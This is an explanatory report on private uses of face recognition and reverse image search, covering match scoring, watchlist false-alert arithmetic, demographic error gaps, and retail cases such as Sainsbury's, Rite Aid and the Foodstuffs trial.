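# Private use of face recognition and image search for self-protection, and where protective use ends

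## Verification, watchlists and open search

Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to one computed from another picture. Image search does something similar with whole pictures to find copies of them online. Police forces and border agencies use face recognition, and so do supermarkets, concert venues, security firms and people at home. Many of these private users say they want to protect themselves, or people in their care, from someone who might do harm.

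Shop watchlists usually contain people who have stolen or been violent there before. The British supermarket chain Sainsbury's used face recognition in 55 stores by July 2026 and planned to add up to 150 more before Christmas, according to Grocery Gazette's *Sainsbury's ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026). When someone on the list walks in, the system alerts trained staff. A person reviews each alert before anyone acts, and the system deletes the images of shoppers who don't match anyone on the list.

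A performer's security staff may use face recognition to look for stalkers. At Taylor Swift's concert in the Rose Bowl, a Los Angeles stadium, in May 2018, fans could stop at a kiosk to watch rehearsal clips. A camera inside it photographed them, and software checked the photographs against a database of hundreds of the singer's known stalkers. The Irish Times' *Taylor Swift used facial recognition software to detect stalkers at concert* took this account from Rolling Stone. *Stalkers, Look What You Made Taylor Swift Do* (Laursen, 2018) shows that it came from a security expert who attended. The stadium later confirmed to IPVM, a trade publication on surveillance, that it had used face recognition.

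Or suppose a woman has agreed to meet a man from a dating app. The evening before, she uploads his profile photo to a search engine to check whether he is who he says he is. Biometric Update, a trade news site, describes dating-app users running such checks with Google's reverse image search and PimEyes, a search engine for faces. Leiden University's *Tinder match?* (2024) describes a trade-off in which swindlers disappear but so does personal privacy.

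### From a face to a score

*Biometric recognition*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the steps. A camera captures an image, or someone supplies a photograph. An algorithm then extracts features from the face as a string of numbers that only another algorithm can use. When an operator stores those numbers for later reference, they become a template. A new face submitted for comparison is the probe, and the software computes the same kind of string from it.

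In current systems, a neural network produces the numbers. Its developers train it on many labelled photographs, with several of each person, until it produces similar lists of numbers for two pictures of the same person and less similar lists for pictures of different people. No single number represents a feature such as the width of the nose. The finished network can compute a template for any face, including those not in the training photographs.

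A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Protego*, use to describe how face search engines work. Think of each template as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. The similarity of templates a and b is the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The upper part multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The lower part divides out the lengths of the arrows, so that only their directions count. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0. Real templates commonly have hundreds of numbers, but a computer does the same arithmetic on them very fast.

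The software reports a match when the score reaches a threshold that someone has chosen. Some products fix the threshold and others let the operator change it. The British government's log, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, lists a threshold of 0.64 at the port of Holyhead, with watchlists of 1,942 people in one deployment and 4,867 in another. During the first, a single camera recorded 2,038 faces over ten sailings and the system raised no alert. The 0.64 is a position on one product's scale, not a 64% probability that two pictures show the same person.

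Two photographs of one person always differ a little, so some true pairs score higher than others. According to *Comparison Scores*, technical documentation from the biometrics vendor Aware, someone who has aged or grown a beard may score below the match threshold, and a stranger may score above it, which is a false match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people the operator is looking for, and a lower one does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both errors, so the ICO warns operators against treating the result as fact.

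### Three kinds of comparison

Everything so far applies equally to a phone, a shop door and a web search. They differ in what the software compares the probe with.

Verification compares someone with a single reference, that of the person they claim to be. A passport gate compares the traveller with the photo in the passport. The ICO also mentions a rental company that has customers upload a scan of their driving licence and another photo of themselves. The person takes part and generally knows what is happening, and if the comparison fails, they often only have to type in a PIN.

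A watchlist is a closed list of people the operator has chosen. It could hold authorised visitors, people banned from particular premises or a wanted criminal, according to the ICO's *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance*. A ban list is a watchlist of people whom a shop or venue wants to keep out. People walking past the camera haven't claimed an identity, so the software compares each face with every entry. A list of 2,000 people means 2,000 comparisons per passer-by, each of which could produce a false match. The system alerts staff only if an entry scores above the threshold. ROC (2018), a face recognition vendor, uses this feature in its glossary to distinguish watchlists from other searches.

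Operators handle alerts differently. In a New Zealand supermarket trial, two employees had to check each match before anyone decided how to respond, according to the law firm Simpson Grierson. At the Australian hardware chain Bunnings, one employee compared the camera footage with the stored image and, if confident, told security guards and store managers. The Bunnings system kept faces that matched nobody for an average of 4.17 milliseconds, according to another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin.

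The system must still read every face, however briefly, to find the few on the list. Mario Trujillo, an attorney at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told the Californian broadcaster KQED that one grocery chain's system was "a dragnet that scans everyone". That accurately describes the mechanics of any watchlist, whether it is run well or badly. But the operator learns much less than the camera takes in. The shop might learn, for example, that a customer resembles the man who threatened a cashier in March. It may not have that man's name, and the comparison doesn't identify the other customers.

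Open search removes that limit. The operator of a face search engine collects photographs from the web, computes a template for each and stores it with the page the photograph came from. When a user uploads a face, the software returns the most similar photographs and their pages. According to Wang and colleagues, the results may include social media activity, personal photos and news reports. They report that the collections of PimEyes and Clearview AI, a company that sells face search to police, contain billions of photos. Nobody chose the people in such an index for anything they had done, and this distinguishes it from a watchlist more than its size does, because even a very long list is a watchlist if somebody had a reason for each entry.

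The form of the answer also changes. The engine Wang and colleagues describe returns a fixed number of nearest faces, so it gives results even when the person is not in the index. Some services may add a cut-off, but the user still has to judge the pictures. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes an "investigational mode", in which human face examiners review perhaps dozens of candidates, from a mode with a high threshold and very short lists. The woman checking her date has to do the same work as these examiners, probably without their training.

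An open search uses the same kind of network as a watchlist and differs only in the collection of faces it searches. Anyone can download such networks, and Wang and colleagues tested ten of them on about 41,000 celebrity pictures. If a person had twenty photos in the database, for example, they took the twenty nearest results and counted how many showed that person. The best network averaged 97% and the weakest 49%. Well-lit celebrities in a small collection are easier to find than a stranger among billions of snapshots, so these figures are a poor guide to the accuracy of a commercial service. They do suggest that a developer's refusal to supply face search won't by itself stop people from getting it elsewhere.

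Reverse image search differs from face search, although people often use the two together. It looks for copies or near-copies of a picture, including cropped or resized ones, whatever the picture shows. If a man on a dating app has stolen a model's portrait, a reverse image search may lead to the model's page and expose him. If he took the photo himself and posted it nowhere else, there is no copy to find. A face search could still find other photographs of him, perhaps from a work outing or a newspaper report, and with them his name and employer. Face search therefore protects against more kinds of lie, but it also reveals far more about a man who hasn't lied.

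### Live recognition and stored footage

An operator can run a face comparison as a person walks through the door or weeks later. Britain's two largest supermarket chains started with different methods. Sainsbury's uses live recognition, which compares shoppers with a watchlist as they arrive. Biometric Update's *Sainsbury's rolls out Facewatch LFR, Tesco gets retrospective with Auror* reports that Tesco chose retrospective recognition, which searches stored images. Auror is a New Zealand company whose platform lets shops record and track crime. Under the plan for the first 40 stores, described in Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Tesco preps ten week trial of Auror retail crime reporting platform*, trained staff at a central security hub would review footage of thefts and serious incidents and, where necessary, run face recognition on stills from it. In November 2026, the privacy campaign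 group Big Brother Watch reported in a notice on a *Daily Mail* article that Tesco would adopt the system across 3,000 stores.

Unlike live recognition, retrospective recognition as Tesco planned it begins with an incident, and the probe is a person whom staff already suspect. Customers who do nothing wrong appear on the recording but need never become probes. But a cashier gets no warning when a violent customer comes back, and that warning is the main protection live recognition offers. The timing of a search doesn't determine what the software compares the probe with. Staff could check a still from last month's footage against the shop's own list or upload it to a search engine covering much of the web.

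Retailers can also move from one to the other without starting again. Tarre (2026) reports in *Auror launches facial recognition tool in UK stores* that in July 2026 Auror launched a live tool in UK stores that draws on the crime data retailers already hold in its platform. Retailers can then build a watchlist using faces from records that staff made to investigate past thefts.

### Who operates the systems

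The smallest operator is an individual with a browser. According to Biometric Update, PimEyes lets anyone upload an image and see where that face appears online. The individual has no colleague to check the result and no entrance where a sign could tell people that face recognition is in use. They alone decide whether to cancel the date, warn a friend, or turn up at somebody's door.

A shop or venue gets most of its power from controlling a place. After a match, a Bunnings employee could call the police or remove the person from the store, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Staff have no general power to search or detain people, beyond the limited right of arrest that many legal systems give to any citizen. Being shut out can still be serious. One critic told KQED that many customers of a discount grocer in the San Francisco Bay Area had no realistic alternative. The critic was speaking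 of shoppers who dislike the scanning, but the lack of an alternative matters more for someone on the ban list.

Security firms do this work for clients such as landlords, stadiums and performers, and a client's list can be used wherever the client goes. In the Swift case, the camera was in Los Angeles and the database was in Nashville. Pooled services combine information from several businesses. The supermarket chain Asda uploads footage of serious incidents to Auror, which combines it with other retailers' reports, according to Asian Trader, a magazine for shopkeepers. Each retailer controls its own watchlist in Auror's live tool, whereas a shared ban list can lead one shop to act on another's accusation.

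Police officers can stop and arrest people. In a pilot in Croydon, south London, officers waited in the street to do so while cameras scanned almost half a million faces, according to Statewatch, a civil-liberties group. Private lists also have a different origin. Southern Co-op, a chain in the south of England, listed people it had identified itself rather than people with criminal convictions, Fortune (2022) reported. The company answered that it kept images only of people "identified and evidenced as an offender". That is a real standard, but the company applies it itself, and no court has to review the evidence. The regulator, the ICO (2021), issued a separate opinion on live face recognition outside law enforcement.

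In practice the separation is getting weaker. Stan (2026) reports in *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* that Facewatch, the company behind the Sainsbury's system, planned to alert police about four seconds after a flagged shopper enters a store. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, speaks of "privatised policing systems" and would reserve the technology for police and intelligence agencies dealing with the most serious crimes. Her position would rule out the supermarket's use along with the abuses, and would leave the cashier, the performer and the woman with a date tomorrow to rely on police who may not arrive in time.

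Face recognition is dual use, meaning the same capability can serve protective or harmful ends without modification. A woman can use a face search to check who her date is, and a stalker can use the same search to identify her. A stadium that can spot a stalker at the gate can also spot a hostile reviewer. Data protection law is of limited help in separating these uses. The ICO explains that, under UK rules, facial data count as biometric if they allow someone to be uniquely identified, whatever the holder intends to do with them. Stricter rules apply when the purpose is to identify someone, but protectors and stalkers both have that purpose.

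Protective and harmful uses of the same capability might differ in whose faces are in the collection, who put them there, and how many uninvolved people the system scans to find a match. They might also differ in what the operator can do next and whether the person identified ever finds out and can object. A regulator inspecting a supermarket can look into all of these, but an AI model that receives only a photo and a request for a name has almost none of this information.

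## What a match proves

When a shop's face recognition system raises an alert, staff must decide how far to trust it. The single accuracy figure that vendors tend to offer is not enough to settle this, because the chance that an alert is right also depends on the length of the watchlist, how many people not on it pass the camera, and how many listed people turn up. Staff can also act wrongly on a correct alert.

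### From one comparison to a day of alerts

Take one innocent visitor and one entry on a watchlist. Call the false match rate f: the probability that the software scores two different people above the threshold. The visitor avoids a false match with that entry with probability 1 − f. If the list has G entries and each comparison is independent of the others, she avoids all of them with probability (1 − f)^G. Her chance of setting off a false alert is therefore

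1 − (1 − f)^G ≈ G · f

The approximation on the right works when G · f is much smaller than 1. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives the same formula and notes that ten times as many people on the list means roughly ten times the risk of a false match, unless the operator raises the threshold.

Suppose f is 2 × 10⁻⁷, or one in five million. (The numbers in this example don't describe any real product.) With 1,000 people on the list, an innocent visitor has a 0.02% chance of setting off an alert, so 10,000 visits produce two false alerts on average. Suppose also that five listed people come in and the system catches 90% of them, which adds an average of 4.5 correct alerts. Then 4.5 of 6.5 alerts, or 69%, are right. A guard who trusts every alert will be wrong almost one time in three, even though only one innocent visitor in 5,000 sets off an alert.

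In general, with L listed visitors, a catch rate h and V innocent visits, the share of alerts that are right is

L · h / (L · h + V · G · f)

If only one listed person comes in, the share of alerts that are right falls to 31%. If none does, every alert is false, and the guard can't tell from an alert whether any listed person has come in that day. If a stricter threshold cut the false match rate f to a tenth of its value and the catch rate to 80%, about 95% of alerts would be right, but the system would miss one listed person in five.

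The deployment at Holyhead, which produced no false alerts, fits this arithmetic. With a list and a crowd of that size, the same f would give about 0.8 false alerts, so seeing none is unsurprising and is weak evidence of how accurate the system was.

NIST gives the example of a casino with 500 known cheats on its list and 10,000 visitors a day. At a false match rate of one in a million comparisons, the system would produce five false alerts a day. NIST expects staff to investigate each one, perhaps by taking more photographs, comparing the faces themselves and looking at the person's car and companions. A supermarket guard with a phone and perhaps half a minute can't check an alert as thoroughly.

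Very short lists produce few false alerts. If a 60,000-seat venue looks for one stalker, the example's f gives 0.012 false alerts per concert, or one in about 83 concerts. If the stalker comes to one show in a hundred, the system will catch him 0.009 times per show on average, so an alert is still slightly more likely to be false than true. But security staff would have to approach somebody only about once in 48 shows, and catching the stalker is worth a polite check that rarely happens. With 300 stalkers on the list, a full scan of the same crowd would produce 3.6 false alerts a night.

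At the other extreme, an open search that compares one face with an index of 3 billion gives G · f = 600. This is the expected number of lookalikes above the threshold. It can no longer be read as a probability, since a false match is practically certain. Ranking the matches by similarity helps a great deal. Patrick Grother, who works on NIST's face recognition tests, put a 2004 portrait of himself into a collection of 12 million people and searched it with later photographs. Grother (2026) reports in *Face Recognition* that ten algorithms ranked the right portrait first even when the search photo showed him in full profile. The collection was 250 times smaller than the one in the example, but the result shows how well current software finds a person who is there. If the person is not there, the nearest faces all belong to strangers, and the first of them may still look convincing.

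### Where the formula bends

Real comparisons are not independent. A regular customer who resembles a listed thief may set off an alert every week, while thousands of other customers never do. One blurred photograph on the list can match many people. Relatives also cause errors, especially identical twins, who look alike to software too and whom Grother puts at 0.7% of the US population. The average number of false matches is still G · f as long as f is the true average for those visitors and those list photographs, but the errors come in clusters and most of them fall on a few people.

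According to NIST, some developers adjust each score based on the rest of the list and others search a prebuilt network of templates, so their products don't compare faces one pair at a time. With some of these algorithms, the false alert rate stays roughly flat as the list grows. The formula doesn't apply to them, and an operator can find their error rate only by testing the whole search, preferably with its own cameras and list.

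### What "99.98%" could mean

Facewatch, which supplies Sainsbury's, puts its accuracy at 99.98%. A percentage needs a denominator, and published accounts of the claim suggest different ones.

The 99.98% figure could be the share of innocent visitors who pass without a false alert. The remaining 0.02% would then be the false-alert rate in the example above, where almost a third of the alerts were wrong. The figure would be true, but a guard who took it to mean that an alert was 99.98% certain to be right would be badly misled.

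The figure could instead be the share of alerts that are correct. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), a critical blog post, reads it roughly this way. The post describes a process in which two algorithms run in sequence, a person checks the result, and the company itself judges which matches were right. Facewatch sent more than 50,000 alerts in April 2026, according to Carroll's *Shoppers Falsely Accused of Stealing by Stores Using AI Facial Recognition Tech* (2026). On this reading, about ten would have been wrong. That would be a very good record if the company learned of its errors, but it may never count a wrongly flagged customer who leaves without complaining.

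Eastern Eye's *Sainsbury's wrongly ejects shopper over facial recognition error* reports the claim as accuracy "in recognising offenders". Taken literally, that is the share of offenders the system recognises, which would be 100% even if it raised an alert for every shopper. The figure therefore doesn't show how often the system flags innocent shoppers.

The 0.02% figure cannot be the error rate for a single comparison. If it were, a shop checking faces against a list of 1,000 would flag about 18% of innocent visitors, which would be unworkable.

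The per-alert reading seems the most natural for a system with human reviewers, but a buyer shouldn't have to guess. The useful information is how many people were scanned, how many alerts there were, and what staff found when they followed up on each one.

### Whose faces the software confuses

So far f has been one number. In practice it varies with the people being compared, sometimes enormously.

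NIST's explanation of its one-to-many results, last updated on 22 December 2025, describes how it searched a collection of border photographs of about 350,000 people, using some 858,000 better portraits of the kind used for visas. NIST grouped people by sex and region of birth (Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia or South Asia), using birthplace as a proxy for ethnicity, which its data don't record. For each algorithm, it chose the threshold at which 0.2% of searches for East European women who were not in the collection produced a false match. It then used that threshold for everybody, as a shop would.

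With one algorithm, about one search in 16 for an East Asian woman falsely matched another East Asian woman. For East European men, the figure was about one in 1,300. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that for East European women. Such gaps arise partly because the collection held more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women, which gave the software more chances to mismatch East Asian women. NIST therefore also estimates the error rate per comparison, which was about four times as high for West African women as for East European women with one algorithm and about 60 times as high with another.

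Those ratios start from a low base, an estimated rate of 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ for East European women, which is about a third of the f in the worked example. At 60 times that rate, a camera that compared a West African woman with 1,000 others from her own group would have a 0.4% chance of making a false match. Ten thousand such visits would produce 38 false alerts, compared with fewer than one if the visitors and the women on the list were all East European.

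False match rates also vary with age. In June 2026, Grother presented results for a March 2023 algorithm that compared pairs of strangers of the same sex, age group and country of birth. It falsely matched about one pair in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 among Kenyan women aged 20 or younger, and one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. The threshold was far looser than would be practical for a shop with a long list, so the ratios between groups are more informative than the rates themselves. These results cover only one algorithm, and NIST finds exceptions to the general pattern, including Chinese algorithms that rarely confuse Chinese faces.

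The number of false matches depends on who is on the list as well as who walks in, because most false matches occur between people in the same group. NIST puts the rate of false matches across its groups at a tenth of the within-group rate or less. It gives a hypothetical example of a list of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and an algorithm that confuses two women a hundred times as often as two men. If 1,000 innocent women and 1,000 innocent men pass the camera, about 200 women and 8 men set off a false alert, although women make up only a fifth of the list. Similarly, if a shop's list consists mainly of young men from one ethnic group, most of the people it wrongly flags will be young men from that group.

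Critics have faulted NIST for testing on photographs far better than those from real cameras. NIST accepts that its images don't cover every defect, but answers that the gaps in false matches between groups appear even in good portraits. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* suggests one possible cause is that developers trained their algorithms on photographs of too few people from some groups. Poor pictures may widen or narrow the gaps, depending on the algorithm, and they can also add errors. Grother shows that two strangers' faces can receive a high similarity score when one picture is only 32 pixels by 24, which is a concern for any shop with a camera high on the ceiling.

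British figures support the same conclusion. Carroll cites 2025 research by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, that found false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The laboratory wasn't testing Facewatch, so these rates can't be assumed to apply to its use in supermarkets.

Test results improve from year to year. The vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had placed first in NIST's largest search test, which covers 12 million identities. It also reported over 40% fewer errors in identifying travellers than its 2025 entry, and a top-tier result for fairness in false positives. The announcement is advertising, but it is consistent with NIST's broader judgement that the leading algorithms are very accurate and still tend to distribute their errors unevenly across groups. NIST advises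 operators to set the threshold for the group with the most false matches, which protects that group but causes more missed matches.

### The wrong face, the wrong person, the wrong entry

A shop can throw out an innocent customer for three reasons. The software may match her face to somebody else's. The software may correctly match another customer, but staff may mistake her for that person. Or the software and the staff may both identify her correctly, but the list wrongly describes her as a thief. A better algorithm or a stricter threshold helps only with the first error, the false match.

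Both companies involved say Warren Rajah's case was of the second kind. Rajah, 42, was shopping at the Sainsbury's in Elephant and Castle, south London, early in 2026 when three members of staff approached him. According to SmarterArticles, one of them looked back and forth between a phone and his face, then nodded to her colleagues. They took his shopping and told him to leave, in front of other customers and without explanation.

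The store was one of six in London where Sainsbury's had recently introduced Facewatch, according to Retail Gazette's *Facial recognition*. Rajah had to send Facewatch a copy of his passport and a photo of himself before it told him he was not on its database, The Independent reported. Sainsbury's apologised, offered him a £75 voucher and called the incident "a case of the wrong person being approached in store". The supermarket had received a genuine alert about somebody else. *Sainsbury's ejects man misidentified as offender* adds the supermarket's statement that Facewatch's technology had not misidentified anyone and that staff had never approached the wrong person before.

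If that account is right, the alert would count as a success in any measure of the software's accuracy. But nobody would have thrown Rajah out without the alert. Staff using a live system receive a picture and then have to find the person in the aisles, so they do a second face search by eye, among everyone in the shop. It makes sense to judge the camera and the guard as one system, and to count Rajah's removal as one of its errors.

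In August, staff at another London Sainsbury's, in East Dulwich, removed a shopper called Matt Arnold, and Facewatch confirmed the next day that they had been wrong to do so. Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected* reports that the company again blamed human error. The second case makes it harder to treat the first as a freak event, but two publicised cases can't establish how often this happens, particularly without the number of alerts in those stores.

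"Human error" also covers failures of the third kind. Biometric Update's *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial recognition* reports that B&M, a discount chain, used the phrase after accusing a man of an earlier theft, though he had paid for his cat treats. The shopper gains little from knowing which of the three went wrong. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* quotes a man who was "scared to go into a shop" after staff at a Home Bargains wrongly accused him.

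Human review can remedy false matches, as companies often say, but comparing strangers' faces is hard. Grother rates current software far above people at this task, especially when the people are tired, hurried, untrained or looking at faces from an unfamiliar group. People may do better at ruling a match out, for instance by spotting a small mark that appears in only one picture. A reviewer who looks for reasons to reject an alert is therefore more useful than one who looks for a resemblance, which the software has already found.

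### Rite Aid

In its complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023) described false alerts in shops in unusual detail. The case was settled, so these are the agency's allegations, but many rest on the company's own records.

Rite Aid's list held at least tens of thousands of people it suspected of crime or other wrongdoing. The company told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and generally kept the pictures indefinitely. Many came from security cameras or employees' phones. The company's rules sensibly required even lighting, a face turned to the camera and no glasses, but it regularly broke them. One employee told the vendor that most of the pictures from the recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because much of the crime happened at night, when the cameras performed worst. An executive complained that a single poor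 entry had caused "dozens of false alerts" on its first day. That entry carried an instruction for staff to contact the police.

Rite Aid chose the threshold together with its vendors. Both vendors disclaimed the accuracy of their alerts, and the company neither asked for test results nor measured false alerts during its pilot. Each alert showed an employee two pictures and an instruction, but generally not the score, so the employee couldn't tell a match that had barely passed the threshold from a strong one. For most entries, the instruction was to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

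Rite Aid's policy called for one to two hours of training, but the company rarely checked whether anyone had received it. The materials explained how to use the software and add people to the list, but included little or nothing about false matches and nothing about how to compare two faces. Staff were supposed to check a match by calling out the listed person's name, but most entries had no name. When the instruction with an alert was to observe a customer or offer service, employees more often recorded asking the customer to leave.

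The location of the alerts should have revealed the problem. Between December 2019 and July 2020, Rite Aid's system raised over 5,000 alerts in stores more than 100 miles from the one that had made the entry. One entry set off over 900 alerts in five days, across more than 130 stores. Another, which employees in the Bronx added in May 2020, produced over 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5% of the chain's total for that period. More than 99% of that entry's alerts came from the Los Angeles area. The simple formula leaves out such clusters, which arise when one bad picture is compared with customers across a continent. If Rite Aid had shown each store only entries from its own region, the Bronx entry would have produced almost no alerts, and the list would have lost little of its protective value.

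Rite Aid could hardly see this, because its staff didn't record an outcome for about two thirds of alerts. According to the FTC, the company's later software let employees report a "bad match", but Rite Aid didn't make sure they did. Staff recorded outcomes for fewer than 3% of the alerts for the Bronx entry, and the entry stayed active even though every recorded outcome was a bad match.

The errors also fell unevenly. About 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in areas where they were not. Alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas were significantly more likely to have low scores, as were alerts for entries with typically female names, and low-scoring alerts were more often false. This pattern fits NIST's tests, but the FTC inferred it from neighbourhoods and first names rather than measuring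 error rates for each group.

In one incident, staff called the police on a Black woman and asked her to leave. Employees described the picture on the list as "a white lady with blonde hair", so rejecting the match would have taken no special skill in comparing faces. In another, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false alert, and her mother missed work because the child was so distressed. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme had named only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

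The settlement bars Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years, according to the FTC. *Rite Aid hit with five-year facial recognition ban over ‘reckless’ use* (Roth, 2023) reports that the company must also delete the customer photos and videos it collected. Rite Aid replied that the allegations concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores, which it had ended before the investigation began (statement quoted in VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*). The FTC says the company used the technology in hundreds of stores, from at least 2012 until 2020.

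## When protection justifies scanning everyone

A live watchlist reads the face of every customer to find a few of them. A shop that wants to run one usually relies on an argument with four premises:

1. Repeat offenders cause serious harm to staff and customers.
2. Recognising them at the door reduces that harm.
3. Milder measures would not do enough.
4. The intrusion on everyone else is small enough to accept.

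The shop's argument needs all four premises to hold. If a guard at the entrance would prevent as many assaults, the scanning is unjustified even when the software works perfectly. Each premise is a matter of degree, so a supermarket where customers threaten people with machetes may have a good case, while a bookshop whose only problem is stolen paperbacks may have none. Much of the public evidence comes from a supermarket trial in New Zealand and a long legal dispute over the Australian hardware chain Bunnings.

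### Harm by people the shop already knows

Bunnings recorded 8,066 threatening, aggressive, intimidating or violent events in its Australian stores in 2025–26, according to Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers' faces across Australia* (2026). In New Zealand, the supermarket chain Woolworths said it was trying face recognition in two Auckland stores because incidents with weapons such as knives and machetes had risen 360% in four years, according to News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026). Both figures come from the companies themselves, and the percentage rise is hard to judge without the starting number.

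A watchlist can only find people already on it, so the share of harm that known offenders cause is more relevant than the total. At Bunnings, repeat offenders accounted for 28% of violent or aggressive incidents between July 2021 and June 2026, the Kyabram Free Press reported. Rita Matulionyte, who studies technology law at Macquarie University, told the newspaper that the system would not affect the "vast majority of incidents".

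Other figures are higher. Foodstuffs North Island, the cooperative behind New Zealand's Pak'nSave and New World supermarkets, attributed almost 38% of all its incidents to repeat offenders in one quarter of 2024. *Retailers welcome WA's facial recognition tech trail* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the Australian Retail Council, an industry body, attributes about 60% of retail crime to 10% of offenders. The figures needn't conflict, because the council counts theft as well as violence, and a thief who is well known across the industry may be new to any one shop.

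The Bunnings figure is the most useful for a shop that wants to protect its staff because it covers only violence and aggression. Applied to last year's total, it gives about 2,260 events, which frightened a great many people. A perfect system could at most have prevented all of these events, and fewer if the count includes each person's first offence.

### What the Foodstuffs trial measured

Foodstuffs had used face recognition since at least 2018. In November 2022, the consumer group Consumer NZ revealed that 29 Foodstuffs stores had it. New Zealand's deputy privacy commissioner then said the company apparently hadn't recorded whether the technology kept anyone safe, and that her office wouldn't want a national rollout without a trial.

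The trial ran in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024. Each store had its own watchlist, and staff could not add anyone under 18 or anyone they thought vulnerable. The cameras made 225,972,004 scans, and the system deleted 99.999% of the faces within a minute, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025). The system raised 1,742 alerts, and staff confirmed 1,208 of them.

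The number of scans is much larger than the number of visits because the cameras scanned the same people repeatedly. The average was about 42,000 scans per store per day, far more than the number of customers a supermarket could serve. An average store had about 70 alerts, or one every three days.

Scarlatti, an analytics firm that evaluated the trial for Foodstuffs, estimated that face recognition reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16%, or about 100 events. That implies about 525 events with the cameras, compared with about 625 without them. Scarlatti's director credited around half of the reduction to staff approaching repeat offenders and the rest to deterrence, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024). Staff approached someone after roughly half of the alerts, or about 870 times, so by the director's estimate they prevented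 about one event for every 17 approaches.

The reliability of the 16% depends on what Scarlatti compared the trial stores with. In a notice published by Scoop, the company had described a controlled trial, with 25 stores using face recognition and a similar number without it. But the stores without it lost interest and sent in less and less data. The evaluation ended up comparing how outcomes changed over time, without random assignment, according to Sagen's *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a critical guest post that cites the regulator's full report by paragraph.

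Unlike a comparison over time, a good control group cancels out whatever affects all stores alike, such as a police campaign or a rise in the cost of living. Recorded crime across all the company's stores fell 8% between the first and second quarters of 2024 and rose by nearly 5% in the third, the NZ Herald reported. Such swings are a sizeable fraction of the effect Scarlatti was trying to measure. An evaluator can adjust for them, and Scarlatti considered its quantitative evidence strong, but reliable control stores would have provided a way to test those adjustments.

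The company's summary gives only a single estimate of the reduction, which is also subject to chance. If Scarlatti had compared 625 independent events in one period with 525 in another of equal length, the 95% range for the true reduction would be about 6% to 25%. Real incidents cluster around a few people, which widens the range.

The estimate also doesn't show where the deterred offenders went. The stores didn't share watchlists, so a man who stayed away from one supermarket could walk into the next with no risk of an alert. If offenders did that, the trial would have made its own stores safer but left cashiers at neighbouring stores worse off.

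Consumer NZ objected to an earlier version of the result. Foodstuffs had announced that the trial avoided an estimated 130 incidents of assault and abuse. Consumer NZ pointed out in *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* that the company had reported the same number across all 320 of its stores in the six months to March 2024. The 25 trial stores could hardly have avoided as many incidents as the whole chain normally had. Consumer NZ asked how many incidents the company had expected in those stores, and Foodstuffs refused to answer.

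This objection doesn't refute the final estimate, which is lower and covers a broader class of behaviour, including disorderly conduct. But it does suggest that "serious harm" needs careful reading. The whole chain recorded 40 assaults between July and September 2024. At that rate, 25 average stores would have had about seven assaults over the length of the trial. Unless the trial stores were far more violent than the rest, most of the 100 averted events were abuse or disorder. Those are worth preventing, but most people don't picture them when a company speaks of serious harm.

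Other retailers report larger effects on weaker evidence. Sainsbury's claimed a 46% fall in logged incidents after a trial that began in two British stores, and said that 92% of offenders did not return, according to The Spectator Australia. The 92% could include people who kept offending in other shops. Supermarket News' *FSNI Facial Recognition Trial Ends* reports that, according to Foodstuffs' chief executive, trial stores became about 40% better than control stores at recognising people with a ban. Better recognition may or may not have reduced harm.

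Face recognition probably reduced harm in the New Zealand stores, since staff can act on a warning and offenders who know about the cameras have a reason to stay away. The size of the effect is much less certain than the headline suggests. Even so, the sister cooperative on the South Island has already used the result in its proportionality assessment, according to Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores*.

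### The 534 unconfirmed alerts

If staff confirmed 1,208 of 1,742 alerts, 534 went unconfirmed. The published figures don't show how many of those were errors by the software, so they don't support an error rate of 31%. An alert could go unconfirmed because two employees looked at the pictures and rejected the match, because the customer had left, or because nobody wrote down the result.

Sagen gives a partial breakdown from the regulator's report. In up to 13 cases, the checking process failed, meaning that staff approached someone without two people verifying the match, or found out afterwards that they had the wrong person. In 70 more, the notes were unclear about whether the person matched and whether anyone approached them. In another 31, staff approached the person but didn't record whether the match was right. Three further records were unclear.

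Sagen adds these up to 117 potential failures. But 104 of them are gaps in the records, and some of those will have been correct matches. Even if all 117 belong to the unconfirmed alerts, more than 400 of those alerts still have no published explanation. If most of them were false matches that staff caught, the human check worked and the customers never noticed.

The harm begins when staff act on a mistaken alert. Scarlatti counted nine approaches to the wrong person, about one in 97, and staff asked two of those people to leave. Foodstuffs said it had "gotten it right over 98% of the time", which is consistent with the figures for approaches but not for alerts, since staff confirmed only 69% of alerts. Consumer NZ had made a similar correction to the preliminary figures, which showed five wrong approaches out of about 875, ten times the rate the company implied.

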